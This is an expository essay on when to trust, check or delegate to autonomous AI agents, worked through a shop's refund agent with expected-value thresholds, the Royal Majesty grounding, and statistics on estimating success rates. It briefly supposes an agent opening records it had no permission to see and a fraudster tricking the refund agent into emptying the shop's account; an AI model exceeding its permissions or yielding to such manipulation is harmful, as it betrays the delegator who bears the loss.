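# Competence and predictability as grounds for relying on autonomous agents

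## Trust, reliance and delegation

An autonomous agent is a system that chooses its own steps in pursuing a task. Many are now AI models that use tools to search files, run code, send messages or move money on someone's behalf. The delegator is the person, organisation or system that hands over the task and bears the result. Delegators seldom watch every step, because delegation is meant to spare them that work, so they act on a belief about whether the agent will do the task properly. Researchers studied such beliefs long before AI agents existed, first among people who depend on one another and later among operators of automatic machinery, and most of the vocabulary for discussing them comes from that research.

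Suppose a shop puts an AI agent in charge of refund requests. When a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken, the agent looks up the order, checks the claim against the shop's refund rules and perhaps asks for a photograph. It then pays, refuses or passes the case to a member of staff. No one has fixed the order of these steps. The shop's owner is the delegator. She loses money if the agent wrongly pays a refund, and she may lose the customer if it wrongly refuses one.

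Anyone who relies on an autonomous agent needs to judge both its competence and its predictability correctly. Competence is the agent's ability to do a given kind of task, measured by how often it succeeds under stated conditions. A refund agent that settles nearly all ordinary requests according to the rules is competent at those, but may still be poor at disputed ones. Predictability is how well an informed observer can foresee, case by case, what the agent will do and whether it will succeed. If the refund agent's owner knows that it makes mistakes on gift vouchers and almost nowhere else, she can predict even its failures. Both qualities are harder to judge in an agent that chooses its own steps than in a fixed machine, because the agent may handle each new case differently, so its past record covers less of what it might do next.

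### Separating the terms

Trust in the narrow sense is the delegator's attitude of being willing to depend on the agent, based on beliefs about what it will do. In ordinary speech, "I trust it" can express a feeling, praise the agent or describe a habit. Trustworthiness consists of the properties of the agent that would make trust in it correct. Reliance is the delegator's conduct in acting on the agent's work, whether or not she checks it first. Delegation is reliance in which the agent also receives the authority to carry out a task or decide a matter, as when the owner lets the refund agent send money without asking her.

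These four terms do not always apply together. Suppose the owner watches a demonstration of a bad agent and comes away eager to depend on it, but never finds time to install it. She trusts the agent, but she does not rely on it or delegate to it, and it is not trustworthy. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of research on how people use automatic systems, mentions industrial operators who trust a system and mean to use it but do not have enough time to engage it. Now suppose the agent is excellent, but the owner is suspicious and answers every request herself. The agent is trustworthy, even though she does not trust it, rely on it or delegate to it.

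A person can rely on an agent without trusting it or delegating to it. A clerk with hundreds of requests waiting might copy out the recommendations of an agent he rightly thinks is careless, while keeping the authority to decide. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) describes similar conduct between people. An employee may cooperate with a colleague she distrusts because a powerful manager would punish any betrayal, or because she has no alternative.

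Delegation includes reliance by definition, but it can occur without trust or trustworthiness. For example, the managers of an understaffed chain of shops might let an agent pay refunds despite doubts about it that turn out to be justified.

Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000) also point out in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability* that trust comes in degrees, while the decision to delegate is a yes or a no, depending on whether the trust is sufficient. Only that decision exposes the delegator to risk. An owner who thinks highly of a refund agent but never gives it a request risks nothing. Lee and See also treat reliance as on or off, but only to keep the discussion manageable, and they add that real reliance is often graded. The two views are broadly compatible, since the owner either grants or withholds a permission but can grant it for small refunds and handle the large ones herself.

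The economist Oliver Williamson argued that in commerce a decision to trust is only a calculation of risk, and that the word "trust" adds nothing to it. Castelfranchi and Falcone concede that he would be right if trust were simply a subjective probability. They reply that the probability comes from beliefs about the other party's competence, willingness and circumstances, and that these beliefs determine what the delegator does about the risk. For example, two business owners might both expect an agent to get one refund in twenty wrong. One thinks the agent misreads long messages, so she might replace free text with a form. The other thinks it reads them well but gives way to customers who insist, so he might take away its power to reopen a refusal. The owners need different precautions even though they hold the same probability, which is a good reason to keep the richer notion of trust.

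### Two definitions of trust

In research on people at work, Mayer and colleagues define trust as "the willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party", where being vulnerable means having something important to lose. Lee and See call this the most widely accepted definition. The willingness must rest on an expectation that the other party will do a particular thing that matters to the truster, and it must hold whether or not the truster can monitor or control the other party.

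A supervisor trusts an employee if she is willing to let him handle an important account. She takes a risk when she actually hands the account over, and Mayer and colleagues treat taking that risk as an outcome of trust, separate from trust itself. In their model, she hands the account over only if her trust in the employee is greater than the risk she sees in the situation apart from him.

Mayer and colleagues name three qualities that make someone worth trusting. Ability is skill in a particular domain, benevolence is good will towards the truster, and integrity is adherence to principles the truster finds acceptable. Ability in one domain does not carry over to another, so a colleague who is good at technical analysis may be the wrong person to ring an important customer. Whether to trust someone therefore depends on the task. Predictability is not one of the three qualities, and Mayer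 and colleagues say it is not enough for trust. If a boss always punishes staff who bring him bad news, he is predictable, but his staff are less likely to tell him when something goes wrong.

Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability, where the agent may be a person or automation. They adopt a sequence from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude in this sequence, and reliance is the behaviour. The distinction is useful because workload and operators' confidence in their own skill also affect whether they rely on a machine, and a researcher who equated trust with reliance could not separate these influences from that of trust.

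The two definitions differ in how they treat vulnerability. Mayer and colleagues make the willingness to be vulnerable part of trust, whereas Lee and See treat vulnerability as a feature of the situation and trust as a favourable attitude towards what the agent will do there. Suppose the owner is convinced that the refund agent would handle requests well, but will not give any software access to her bank account. She can be said to trust the agent on Lee and See's definition, but not on Mayer and colleagues' older one. Lee and See accordingly count the older definition among those that make trust an intention. Mayer and colleagues themselves at one point call the willingness an attitude, however, so the two definitions are closer than this classification suggests.

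They differ too over what a person can trust. Mayer and colleagues limit trust to an identifiable party whom the truster perceives as acting with volition. A farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain, but he does not trust the weather. Whether a refund agent passes this test depends on how the owner sees it, since the test concerns her perception. Lee and See admit automation without any such condition, though they grant that a machine has no intentions of its own and embodies those of its designers. (Philosophers still dispute whether anyone can trust a machine, or only rely on it.)

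The meaning of trustworthiness depends on the definition of trust. In one diagram, Lee and See equate trustworthiness with the automation's capability, which leaves out whether the agent uses its ability for the delegator. In their fuller account, people base their trust in automation on its performance (what it does), its process (how it works) and its purpose (why the designers built it). Ability and predictability both fall under performance, although an agent can have much of one and little of the other.

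Lee and See describe an experiment that helps show how far findings about trust between people apply to machines. Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000) had participants operate a semi-automatic pasteurisation plant in which they could delegate control of a pump. In one condition they could delegate to an automatic controller, and in another to what they believed was a second operator but was actually the same controller. Participants' trust was more closely related to their decision to delegate when they knew they were dealing with a machine. When they thought they were dealing with a person, those who believed that others saw them as untrustworthy were more willing to hand over control. A possible explanation is that operators feel they share responsibility with a human partner but remain responsible themselves when they delegate to a machine. If so, trust may affect how much people rely on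 an agent more than how much they rely on a colleague.

### Misuse and disuse

People can rely on an agent when they should not, or fail to rely on it when they should. Lee and See call the first misuse and the second disuse, terms they take from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). Misuse often happens because people unknowingly violate an assumption that the agent depends on to work well.

Lee and See's examples of misuse include the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which ran onto a shoal near Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, on 10 June 1995 with 1,509 people aboard. She was about 17 nautical miles from where her officers thought she was. Nobody was injured, but the grounding cost about $7 million in damage and lost revenue. In *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American agency that investigates transport accidents,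 traced the error to an antenna cable. About 52 minutes after the ship left Bermuda for Boston, the cable's connection had separated enough to cut off the satellite signal. The GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from her speed and heading without correcting for wind or current. The autopilot did not detect the change and steered by these estimates while wind and sea pushed the ship to the west-southwest.

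The receiver did give a warning, a one-second series of chirps and very small letters on a screen in the chart room, away from the officers' main console. Earlier GPS trouble had usually come with erratic movement of the radar map and an autopilot alarm, so a steady map and a silent alarm gave the officers no cause for suspicion. But the alarm compared the GPS position with the autopilot's own dead reckoning, and the two agreed once both were calculated from the same speed and heading. The officers also marked the ship's position on the chart by hand every hour, but they copied it from the GPS, so this was no check either. Loran-C, a separate radio navigation system, showed the correct position at the site of the grounding, and regular comparison with it should have exposed the error.

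The officers interpreted what was outside the ship to fit what the display showed. The chief officer saw a radar target when and where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the shipping lanes, and assumed it was that buoy. It was probably a different buoy, which marked a wreck. The second officer told the master that he had seen the next buoy, although he had not, and later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track". When lookouts reported red lights, and later blue and white water dead ahead, he acknowledged the reports but did nothing. Lee and See write that the ship drifted off course for 24 hours, while the NTSB says that the crew missed the error for more than 34 hours, although its own clock times give about 33 and a half.

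The NTSB named the watch officers' overreliance on automation as a probable cause, along with poor training, deficiencies in the design of the bridge system and its procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on what he was told. Misuse is therefore not always the user's fault alone. The investigators also thought that three and a half years of good service from the GPS may have persuaded the officers that they no longer needed a second source. That record was fair evidence of competence while the signal lasted, but little evidence of how the system would behave without one, and the officers misunderstood how it could fail. A refund agent could fail similarly if the shop's order database stopped updating and the agent kept making decisions from old records, in replies as fluent as before.

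Disuse is harder to notice because it results in a missed benefit. Lee and See cite field studies by Shoshana Zuboff (1988), in which some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined the benefits the mills could have gained from them. This counts as disuse only if the controllers were good enough to be worth using, as Lee and See assume. Zuboff also quotes an operator who used to judge a boiler by its sound and the colour of the fire, and who felt uncomfortable once computerisation had taken him away from both. Someone in that position has lost the evidence he used to act on, so his reluctance is more than stubbornness, even if the new controller is better than he was.

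A favourable opinion of machines does not prevent disuse. Dzindolet and colleagues (2002) found that people were more likely to disuse automated aids than human ones, even though the same people said they preferred automated aids. An owner who praises her refund agent but still redoes all its work by hand would fit this pattern, and a survey of her attitude would not reveal the disuse.

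## Why good reliance depends on accurate beliefs

Calling someone's reliance on an agent misuse or disuse implies that they had a better option. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, provides a standard for judging such claims. It ranks options by expected value, the average of an option's possible results weighted by their probabilities. Someone who faces the same kind of choice many times does best on average by taking the option with the highest expected value each time.

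A delegator's best option depends on the agent's chance of success and on the stakes, meaning the benefit of a success, the harm from a failure and the resources needed to check. She does not know the true chance, so she has to choose based on what she believes it to be. If that belief leads her to a different option from the one she would choose knowing the true chance, she loses the difference in value between the two.

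### The refund agent in numbers

The shop owner can settle each refund request herself, check the agent's decision before it takes effect, or let the agent's decision stand unchecked. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) presents a mathematical model of office work with the same three options.

Suppose she measures each outcome in dollars relative to settling the request herself, which counts as 0. If the agent decides correctly, she saves $10. If it decides wrongly and nobody notices, she loses $40, either in money paid out or in a customer turned away. A check costs $3. For now, assume that a check always exposes a wrong decision and that she then settles the request herself.

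Let p be the chance that the agent decides correctly. An unchecked decision gains 10 with probability p and loses 40 with probability 1 − p, so its expected value is 10p − 40(1 − p), or 50p − 40. A check subtracts 3 whether or not the decision is right, but it prevents the loss from a wrong one, so delegation with a check is worth 10p − 3.

| Chance of success | Do it herself | Delegate and check | Leave unchecked | Best option |
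|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0 | −1 | −30 | Do it herself |
| 0.50 | 0 | 2 | −15 | Delegate and check |
| 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 0 | Delegate and check |
| 0.85 | 0 | 5.5 | 2.5 | Delegate and check |
| 0.95 | 0 | 6.5 | 7.5 | Leave unchecked |

The best option changes at two break-even probabilities. Below 0.30, the owner should do the work herself, because 10p is less than the cost of the check. Between 0.30 and 0.925, she should delegate and check. Above 0.925, she should delegate without checking, because checking costs more than the failures it would prevent. If she could not check, there would be only one threshold, at 0.80, where delegating would be worth the same to her as doing the work herself.

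The lower threshold is the cost of a check divided by the saving from a success (3/10, or 0.30). The upper threshold is 1 minus the cost of a check divided by the cost of an unnoticed failure (1 − 3/40, or 0.925). If a failure cost 400, the upper threshold would rise to 0.9925 and the lower one would not change. If a check cost 8, both thresholds would be 0.80, and if it cost more than that, the owner should either do the work herself or delegate it without checking.

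Doctors have long used a rule of this form. Pauker and Kassirer derived it in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) for a physician who suspects a disease. The physician should withhold treatment if the probability of disease is below a "testing" threshold, treat without a test if it is above a "test-treatment" threshold, and test if it is in between. Both thresholds follow from the test's reliability and risks and the treatment's benefits and risks.

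*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes a program, LookOut, that applied the same reasoning. LookOut read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule an appointment. At low probabilities it did nothing, at intermediate ones it asked, and at high ones it opened the calendar and filled in the details. The thresholds depended on the values of the possible outcomes, so they changed with circumstances. The program should require a higher probability before acting when the user is absorbed in other work, because an unwanted calendar does more harm then, and a lower one when the user is in a hurry, because failing to help does more harm.

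LookOut's users could also set the two thresholds directly. Horvitz notes that doing so implicitly puts values on the outcomes. For example, the shop owner might decide to stop checking once the agent is right 99 times in 100. If each check costs 3, this rule makes sense only if an unnoticed failure costs her 300. If a failure actually costs 40, she is checking too much, even if her belief about the agent is accurate.

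Two features of a task largely determine these costs. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, call them verifiability, how hard and expensive it is to confirm the outcome, and reversibility, how far the effects can be undone. A computer can easily check a formal proof, whereas open-ended research needs either a highly trusted agent or laborious oversight. Sending an email is irreversible, unlike drafting one. Suppose the shop could always catch and reverse a wrong refund within a day, so that a failure cost only 5. The owner would then need to check only if the agent's chance of success was between 0.30 and 0.40, and a rough idea of its competence would usually be enough.

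### What a false belief costs

Suppose the owner believes that the agent succeeds with probability 0.95, when the true probability is 0.85. She leaves its decisions unchecked and gets 2.5 per request instead of the 5.5 she would get by checking, a loss of 3. If she believes 0.85 when the truth is 0.95, she checks unnecessarily and gets 6.5 instead of 7.5, a loss of 1. If she believes 0.80 when the truth is 0.50, her error is the largest of the three, but she loses nothing because she checks, and checking is the better choice at both probabilities.

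A false belief therefore causes a loss only if a threshold lies between it and the truth. The loss grows with the distance from the truth to the threshold, by 0.4 per percentage point for the upper threshold and 0.1 for the lower one. When the truth is very close to a threshold, a slight error can change what the owner does but hardly changes what she gets. Large losses come from beliefs that are badly wrong and fall on the other side of a threshold from the truth. If she believed 0.95 and the truth were 0.50, she would lose 17 per request.

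Too much trust in the agent can do more harm than too little. At worst, an owner who wrongly leaves the agent unchecked loses 40 per request, while one who wrongly does everything herself forgoes 10. The thresholds already account for this difference, which is why the agent must be right more than nine times in ten before she stops checking. If she also lowered her estimate of the agent's success rate to be safe, she would count the same risk twice.

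This way of weighing mistakes follows *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which studies people choosing between their own judgement and an AI's recommendation. The paper measures misplaced reliance by the payoff it loses, because a simple count would give every instance the same weight. In its extreme case, neither the person's judgement nor the AI's recommendation carries any information about the right answer, so the person would do equally badly by following the AI always, never or half the time.

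Guo and colleagues also separate false beliefs from poor choices. Suppose an owner doesn't check an agent that succeeds 85 per cent of the time. She may think it succeeds 95 per cent of the time, and showing her its results on a set of test cases could correct that. Or she may know the true figure but not have worked out that checking is worthwhile. More test results won't help her then, though a clearer display or a better incentive might. Accurate beliefs are necessary for consistently good reliance, but they don't guarantee it.

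A harmless error can become harmful when costs change or when the same belief is used for another decision. Suppose the owner who believes the agent's success rate is 0.80, when it is really 0.50, loses an assistant, and a check now costs her 6. The thresholds move to 0.60 and 0.85. She still checks, which would be right if the rate were 0.80, but at 0.50 she loses 1 per request compared with working alone. She may also use the same belief to plan her staff's hours. If she expects them to redo 20 requests in every hundred, she will be short of people when they have to redo 50.

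### Checks that miss failures

Real checks miss some wrong decisions. Suppose a check catches only 70 per cent of them, and each one it misses loses the owner 40, as before. Checked delegation is then worth 10p − 3 − 12(1 − p), or 22p − 15. The thresholds move to about 0.68 and 0.89, so the range in which checking is best shrinks by two-thirds. A poor agent is no longer worth using even with checks, because they miss too many of its wrong decisions. The owner should also stop checking a good agent at a lower p, because each check now prevents less harm.

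Perfect checks protected an owner who believed the agent's success rate was 0.80 when it was 0.50. If three in ten failures get past her checks, the same belief still leads her to delegate and check, but she now loses 4 per request, when she could have had 0 by doing the work herself. As checks get weaker, the delegator needs a more accurate belief about the agent, and she also needs an accurate belief about the checks. An owner who knows that the agent succeeds half the time, but wrongly believes that her checks catch every failure, expects to gain 2 per request and also loses 4. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* made this second kind of mistake. Their hourly plots of the ship's position could not reveal the GPS's error because they took the positions from the same GPS.

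If a check caught less than 37.5 per cent of failures, the owner should not pay 3 for it at any value of p. Some real checks may be that weak. Huang and colleagues estimate one clinician's catch rate from a dataset of chest X-ray readings, counting a reading as correct only if it matches the experts on all 14 conditions. By that standard, the clinician was right in about 45 per cent of 38 cases when working alone, the AI was right in 37 per cent, and the clinician with access to the AI's output was right in 39 per cent. Their model implies that the clinician caught only about 9 per cent of the AI's errors and corrected fewer than half of those, although checking took more than 60 per cent as long as an unaided reading.

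The figure is uncertain. With 38 cases, the gap between 37 and 39 per cent amounts to a single case. The model also assumes that a checker never changes a correct output to a wrong one, so if the clinician wrongly overrode some of the AI's correct readings, the true catch rate was higher. Huang and colleagues offer the exercise as a demonstration of how to fit the model to data, not as a test of the model. It does show, however, that time spent on checking is poor evidence of how many errors the checking catches.

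The owner loses by overriding correct work. If her check also raised a false alarm on one correct decision in ten, she would redo those requests by hand and lose the saving of 10 on each. Checking would then be best only between about 0.71 and 0.86.

These calculations assume that a check either passes or fails a decision, with a fixed rate of error. Many checks instead produce a degree of suspicion, and the person checking decides how much is enough to act on. Mungan argues in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that the best cut-off for a graded medical test depends on how likely the disease was beforehand, and that threshold models that ignore this recommend too little testing. The same should hold for refunds. The owner can redo any request that looks slightly odd if she doubts the agent, and only those that look clearly wrong if the agent is good. Since she could still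 use a single cut-off if that were best, being able to adjust it can't make checking less valuable, and the range in which checking is worthwhile is probably somewhat wider than 0.68 to 0.89.

### The cost of better evidence

Improving a belief costs something, and the improvement is not always worth it. Suppose the owner thinks the agent's true success rate is equally likely to be 0.85 or 0.95, and that her checks are perfect again. Her overall probability of success is 0.90, so she should check, which is worth 6 per request. If she could learn the true rate, she would check at 0.85, which is worth 5.5, and leave the agent alone at 0.95, which is worth 7.5, for an average of 6.5. The knowledge is therefore worth 0.5 per request. A trial that cost 200 and settled the question would recover its cost after 400 requests, and a less conclusive trial would take longer. If she were instead unsure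 whether the rate was 0.50 or 0.80, the knowledge would be worth nothing, since she would check either way.

According to Castelfranchi and Falcone, a delegator has enough evidence about an agent when more evidence seems to be worth less to her decision than the time and other resources needed to get it. If she keeps gathering evidence after that, she has too much trust in one sense, because she has made herself surer of the agent than the decision required. They call this excessive prudence rather than over-confidence, since her trust is well founded. They reserve "over-confidence" for people who overestimate an agent, or who judge it correctly but accept too much risk or ignorance.

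They also list what delegators lose by being too cautious. Such people miss good partners, waste time and cause conflicts by imposing too many controls, and specify the task so closely that the other party cannot use its own knowledge. For example, the owner who writes forty rules for handling a broken kettle may make her agent worse at refunds.

The stopping rule can fail because she has to use her current belief to estimate the value of evidence that might overturn it. If she is certain that the agent succeeds 95 per cent of the time, a trial looks like a waste of money, even if the true rate is 50 per cent and the trial would save her 17 per request. A few cheap checks are therefore a sensible precaution even when she feels sure of the agent and calculates that they are worth nothing.

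Delegation has overheads besides gathering evidence. Tomašev and colleagues include negotiating and specifying the task, verifying the result and the delegator's own deliberation. They argue that careful delegation may not be worthwhile for short, routine, low-stakes tasks below a certain level of complexity, because the overhead may exceed the task's value. Suppose the owner spends 500 on writing the instructions and connecting the agent to her order system. With a success rate of 0.85 and perfect checks, she recovers this after 91 requests. A shop with two refunds a month would take almost four years to recover it, so its owner has little reason to find out how competent the agent is.

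### Damage that no probability excuses

Expected value can justify risking any loss if the gain is large enough or the loss is unlikely enough. Castelfranchi and Falcone think that good decision-makers sometimes refuse such risks. In their model, the delegator has an "acceptable damage" threshold and rejects any option whose worst result exceeds it, however unlikely that result is and however much she stands to gain.

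Suppose each request carries a one in ten million chance that a fraudster tricks the refund agent into emptying the shop's account of 50,000, which would close the business. The expected loss is half a cent per request. By the earlier arithmetic, the owner should ignore this risk, but she might reasonably refuse to take it.

One can defend her without giving up expected value. Losing the business may be far worse for her than the sum of 50,000 suggests, and she could enter a larger number for it. But for any finite number, a small enough probability makes the risk acceptable, so this defence does not justify the absolute limit that Castelfranchi and Falcone describe. A more practical defence is that nobody can tell one in ten million from one in ten thousand from a few hundred refunds. At one in ten thousand, the expected loss would be 5 per request, enough to wipe out most of what the agent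 saves. A fixed limit means she need not rely on a probability she cannot estimate.

Taken literally, though, the limit would rule out every option, because the owner could also be defrauded of everything while handling requests herself. The limit is more useful as a guide to how much authority to give the agent. If the agent can pay at most 100 per request and 1,000 per day, the worst it can do before someone notices is tolerable, and the owner can return to weighing probabilities. She then needs accurate beliefs only about ordinary mistakes, which are common enough to count, and not about catastrophes.

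### The delegator's own skill

Setting the value of the owner's own work at 0 hides a belief about the owner's ability, which may also be false. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, use expected value to decide whether a person or a machine should watch for faults in a system. Their criterion requires the probability that each will miss a fault or raise a false alarm, the gains and losses from right and wrong decisions, and the prior probability of a fault. Half of the required error rates are therefore the person's. Tomašev and colleagues similarly argue, in discussing trust, that a delegator must know its own capabilities as well as the agent's, since it might do better to complete the task itself.

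Suppose a request that the owner settles correctly is worth 0, and that she gets one in ten wrong, with each error worth −40. Her own work is then worth an average of −4 per request. If she cannot check the agent, the success rate at which she should hand over the work falls from 0.80 to 0.72. An owner who thinks herself infallible would reject an agent with a success rate of 0.78, which is worth −1 per request, and go on doing work worth −4. This disuse could occur even if she knew the agent's success rate exactly. Underrating her own skill would instead lead to misuse.

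Her opinion of herself matters less when checks are available and catch every failure. If she also wrongly decides one in ten of the requests she redoes, the thresholds become about 0.21 and 0.92, and the upper one hardly changes. But someone who decides one request in ten wrongly would probably not catch every wrong decision by the agent, since she probably misreads the same awkward cases when she checks as when she decides. If so, overrating her own judgement would lead her to overrate her checks too.

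### When someone else bears the loss

So far the owner has both made the choice and borne its consequences. In a larger firm these roles often fall to different parties, and Huang and colleagues built their model to study that case. A worker chooses how to use the AI based on what he stands to gain or lose, which differs from what the institution stands to gain or lose. In their basic model, the worker is rational and knows exactly how good the AI is, but he may still delegate too much and check too little from the institution's point of view.

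Suppose the owner hires a clerk who values his time as she does but faces only a reprimand for an unnoticed failure. He counts the reprimand as a loss of 10, so he would stop checking once the agent succeeds 70 per cent of the time, instead of 92.5 per cent. While the agent succeeds 65 per cent of the time, he checks every decision and the shop gains 3.5 per request. If an update raises the agent's success rate to 75 per cent and the clerk correctly notices the improvement, he stops checking and the shop loses 2.5 per request. The shop does worse even though the agent is more competent and the clerk's belief is accurate. Huang and colleagues find the same effect in their model among workers who are poor at verification.

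A false belief can help in such a firm. If the agent's true rate is 0.85 and the clerk thinks it is 0.65, his pessimism makes him check, and the shop gets 5.5 instead of 2.5. Huang and colleagues studied both overestimates and underestimates in a case where the AI's true success rate was 0.65. Workers who believed it was 0.70 more often delegated too much, which widened the range of workers whose output got worse. Workers who believed it was 0.60 did more by hand, which prevented some harmful delegation but also lost some of the AI's benefits.

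The argument for accurate beliefs therefore holds without qualification only for a delegator who bears the full result of the choice. For anyone else, correcting a belief may remove an error that happened to offset a bad incentive. That is a poor reason to keep employees misinformed, because the same pessimism only leads to wasted checks once the agent is good enough to leave alone. The shop would do better to change the clerk's incentives. At a true rate of 0.85, a bonus of 2 for each check would persuade him to check and still leave the shop 1 better off per request. Huang and colleagues find that such rewards increase checking in their model, provided the employer can observe the worker's effort. If the shop can see only whether the clerk has ticked a box, he can collect the bonus without checking.

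## What an agent's competence is and how it is estimated

The owner can calculate her thresholds from costs she knows, but she has to estimate the agent's chance of success from evidence. Competence here is a success rate for one kind of task under stated conditions, so a single agent has many such rates. This is close to what Mayer and colleagues call "ability". They preferred that word because "competence" suggested to them skills in a single fixed domain, and they wanted a term for something that varies with the task and the situation, as a success rate does.

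Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a claim about an AI system's reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence. An average benchmark score provides little of this. It measures what the system can do, but not how dependably it will work once deployed.

The measured success rate can change a lot depending on what counts as failure. Pan and colleagues count a correct result as a failure if the agent broke a rule to get it, for example by opening records it had no permission to see. They count it as a success when an agent recognises that it cannot support a conclusion and passes the case to a person. Suppose the refund agent decides 70 requests in a hundred correctly, passes 28 to staff and gets 2 wrong. By their count it succeeds 98 per cent of the time, but the owner still has to settle the 28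 herself. Without checks, the agent is worth 6.2 per request to her, not the 9 her formula would give for a success rate of 0.98. She would do better to record escalated requests separately.

The conditions include the model and the instructions, tools and permissions around it. Pan and colleagues want developers to retest the affected parts whenever any of these changes, because the earlier evidence may no longer apply. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, saw a small effect of this kind when it replaced the software that runs its tests. It compared five models on the same tasks under the old and new software, and two of them, GPT-4o and o3, scored significantly higher under the old software (METR, 2026).

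### Choosing the reference class

A customer in Norway disputes the shop's refusal to refund a kettle. Her request counts as a refund, a foreign-currency refund and a disputed refund, and the agent has a different success rate for each. Philosophers of probability call the difficulty of choosing between these rates the reference-class problem. Every case belongs to many classes, and the laws of probability do not determine which one is right.

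Suppose the owner has gone back over the agent's last 1,000 decisions and found the following.

| Kind of request | Requests | Decided correctly | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisputed, home currency | 900 | 882 | 0.98 |
| Undisputed, foreign currency | 60 | 54 | 0.90 |
| Disputed, home currency | 30 | 18 | 0.60 |
| Disputed, foreign currency | 10 | 4 | 0.40 |
| All requests | 1,000 | 958 | 0.958 |

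If she treats the Norwegian request simply as a refund, its chance of success is 0.958. That is above 0.925, the rate at which she should stop checking, so she would not check the decision. The chance is 0.83 (58 of 70) if she treats it as a foreign-currency refund, 0.55 (22 of 40) as a disputed refund, and 0.40 as both. These are all below 0.925, so on any of them she should check. If 0.40 is right, the request is worth 1 to her with a check, and she would lose 20 on average without one.

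The narrowest class resembles the new case most closely but has the fewest records. Four successes in ten are compatible with true rates from about 0.12 to 0.74, so the owner cannot tell whether to delegate such requests. If she narrowed the class further, to Norwegian customers disputing kettles, she might have no records left. A sensible compromise is the narrowest class with enough records for her to choose between her options. Even a crude division helps, since she would gain 7.90 per request by leaving every request unchecked, but 8.56 by leaving only the 900 simplest unchecked and checking the other hundred.

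She also has to recognise the class before the agent's decision takes effect. She cannot identify in advance the requests that the agent will misread, although they would be the ideal class to check. She can see the currency at once, but a dispute may emerge only after several messages.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

If an agent succeeds with probability 0.8 on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 1 − 0.2⁵, or 0.9997. The chance that all five succeed is 0.8⁵, or 0.33. A developer could honestly advertise this agent as nearly certain to solve the problem, even though about two-thirds of five-attempt runs would include at least one failure.

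The first figure is the relevant one for a delegator who can easily recognise a good attempt and discard the others, as a programmer can when tests show whether the code works. A shop cannot do this with decisions it sends to customers, because it cannot send a customer five and keep the best. Pan and colleagues recommend reporting how often all of the repeated trials succeed, and they would count a trial as successful only if it also caused no collateral damage.

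A long run without mistakes requires a very high success rate per request. At a rate of 0.95, the agent gets through a day of 20 requests without a mistake only 36 per cent of the time. It would need a rate of 0.983 to have an even chance of a faultless day with 40 requests. The owner seldom needs a faultless day, since each refund is separate and her profit depends on the average. But a single refund is correct only if every step in it is correct. If the agent must read the message, find the order, apply the rule and pay the right amount, and each step has a 0.95 probability of success, it completes the refund correctly only 81 per cent of the time.

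These calculations assume that attempts are independent, which is often false when an agent repeats the same task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives an example from OpenAI's GPT-5 on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50 per cent chance on each mixed task, its average success rate would be 0.5. With independent attempts, that rate would give it a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in five tries. The actual figure would be 66 per cent, because more attempts don't help on the tasks it always fails. Its chance of succeeding all five times would be 34 per cent instead of 3, because it always succeeds on some tasks.

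### What a short record proves

An agent with failure rate f completes n independent requests without a failure with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. For 20 requests, this probability is 0.05 when f is about 0.14. After 20 requests without a failure, the owner can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the agent fails at most about 14 per cent of the time. This means that an agent with a higher failure rate would have less than a 5 per cent chance of producing the same record, not that this agent has a 95 per cent chance of being within the limit. For any record without failures, the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of requests.

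A failure rate of 14 per cent is nearly twice the 7.5 per cent at which the owner should stop checking. To exclude success rates below 0.925 at the same level of confidence, she needs 39 successes without a failure. If one request goes wrong, she needs 62 requests in all, including the failure. If an unnoticed failure costs 400, the threshold rises to 0.9925 and she needs 398 successes in a row.

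Good agents often fail such a test. An agent with a true success rate of 0.95 is good enough to leave unchecked, but it has only a 14 per cent chance of getting through 39 requests without a mistake. Even at a true rate of 0.99, the chance is only about two in three. A record that includes failures can also be inconclusive. If an agent decides 95 of 100 requests correctly, its true rate could still be below the threshold of 0.925, because an agent exactly at the threshold would do at least that well 23 per cent of the time.

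The bound is also stricter than the owner's best estimate. If she began by thinking every success rate equally likely, then after 20 successes she should expect the agent to get the next request right with probability 21/22, or about 0.955. Expected value depends on this estimate, so by her own estimate she could already stop checking. But with only 20 requests, the estimate still depends heavily on what she believed beforehand. The bound doesn't depend on a starting belief, so it is more useful for convincing a business partner who began with a lower opinion of the agent.

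### Independent and representative cases

A record supports these conclusions only if its cases are independent and resemble future cases. If an agent handles twenty requests about one faulty batch of kettles, it has solved one problem twenty times. Those requests are little evidence of how it would handle a late parcel.

Pan and colleagues show how much dependence between events can matter. They used companies' reports of each time a self-driving car left autonomous mode during tests in California between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo's monthly counts had about twice the variance that independent events would have produced. An analysis that ignored this suggested that Waymo's rate was slowly falling, but after allowing for the extra variance, they could not distinguish the trend from no change. Doubling the variance is roughly equivalent to halving the number of cases, so if refund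 errors clustered to the same degree, 39 clean requests would provide about as much evidence as 20.

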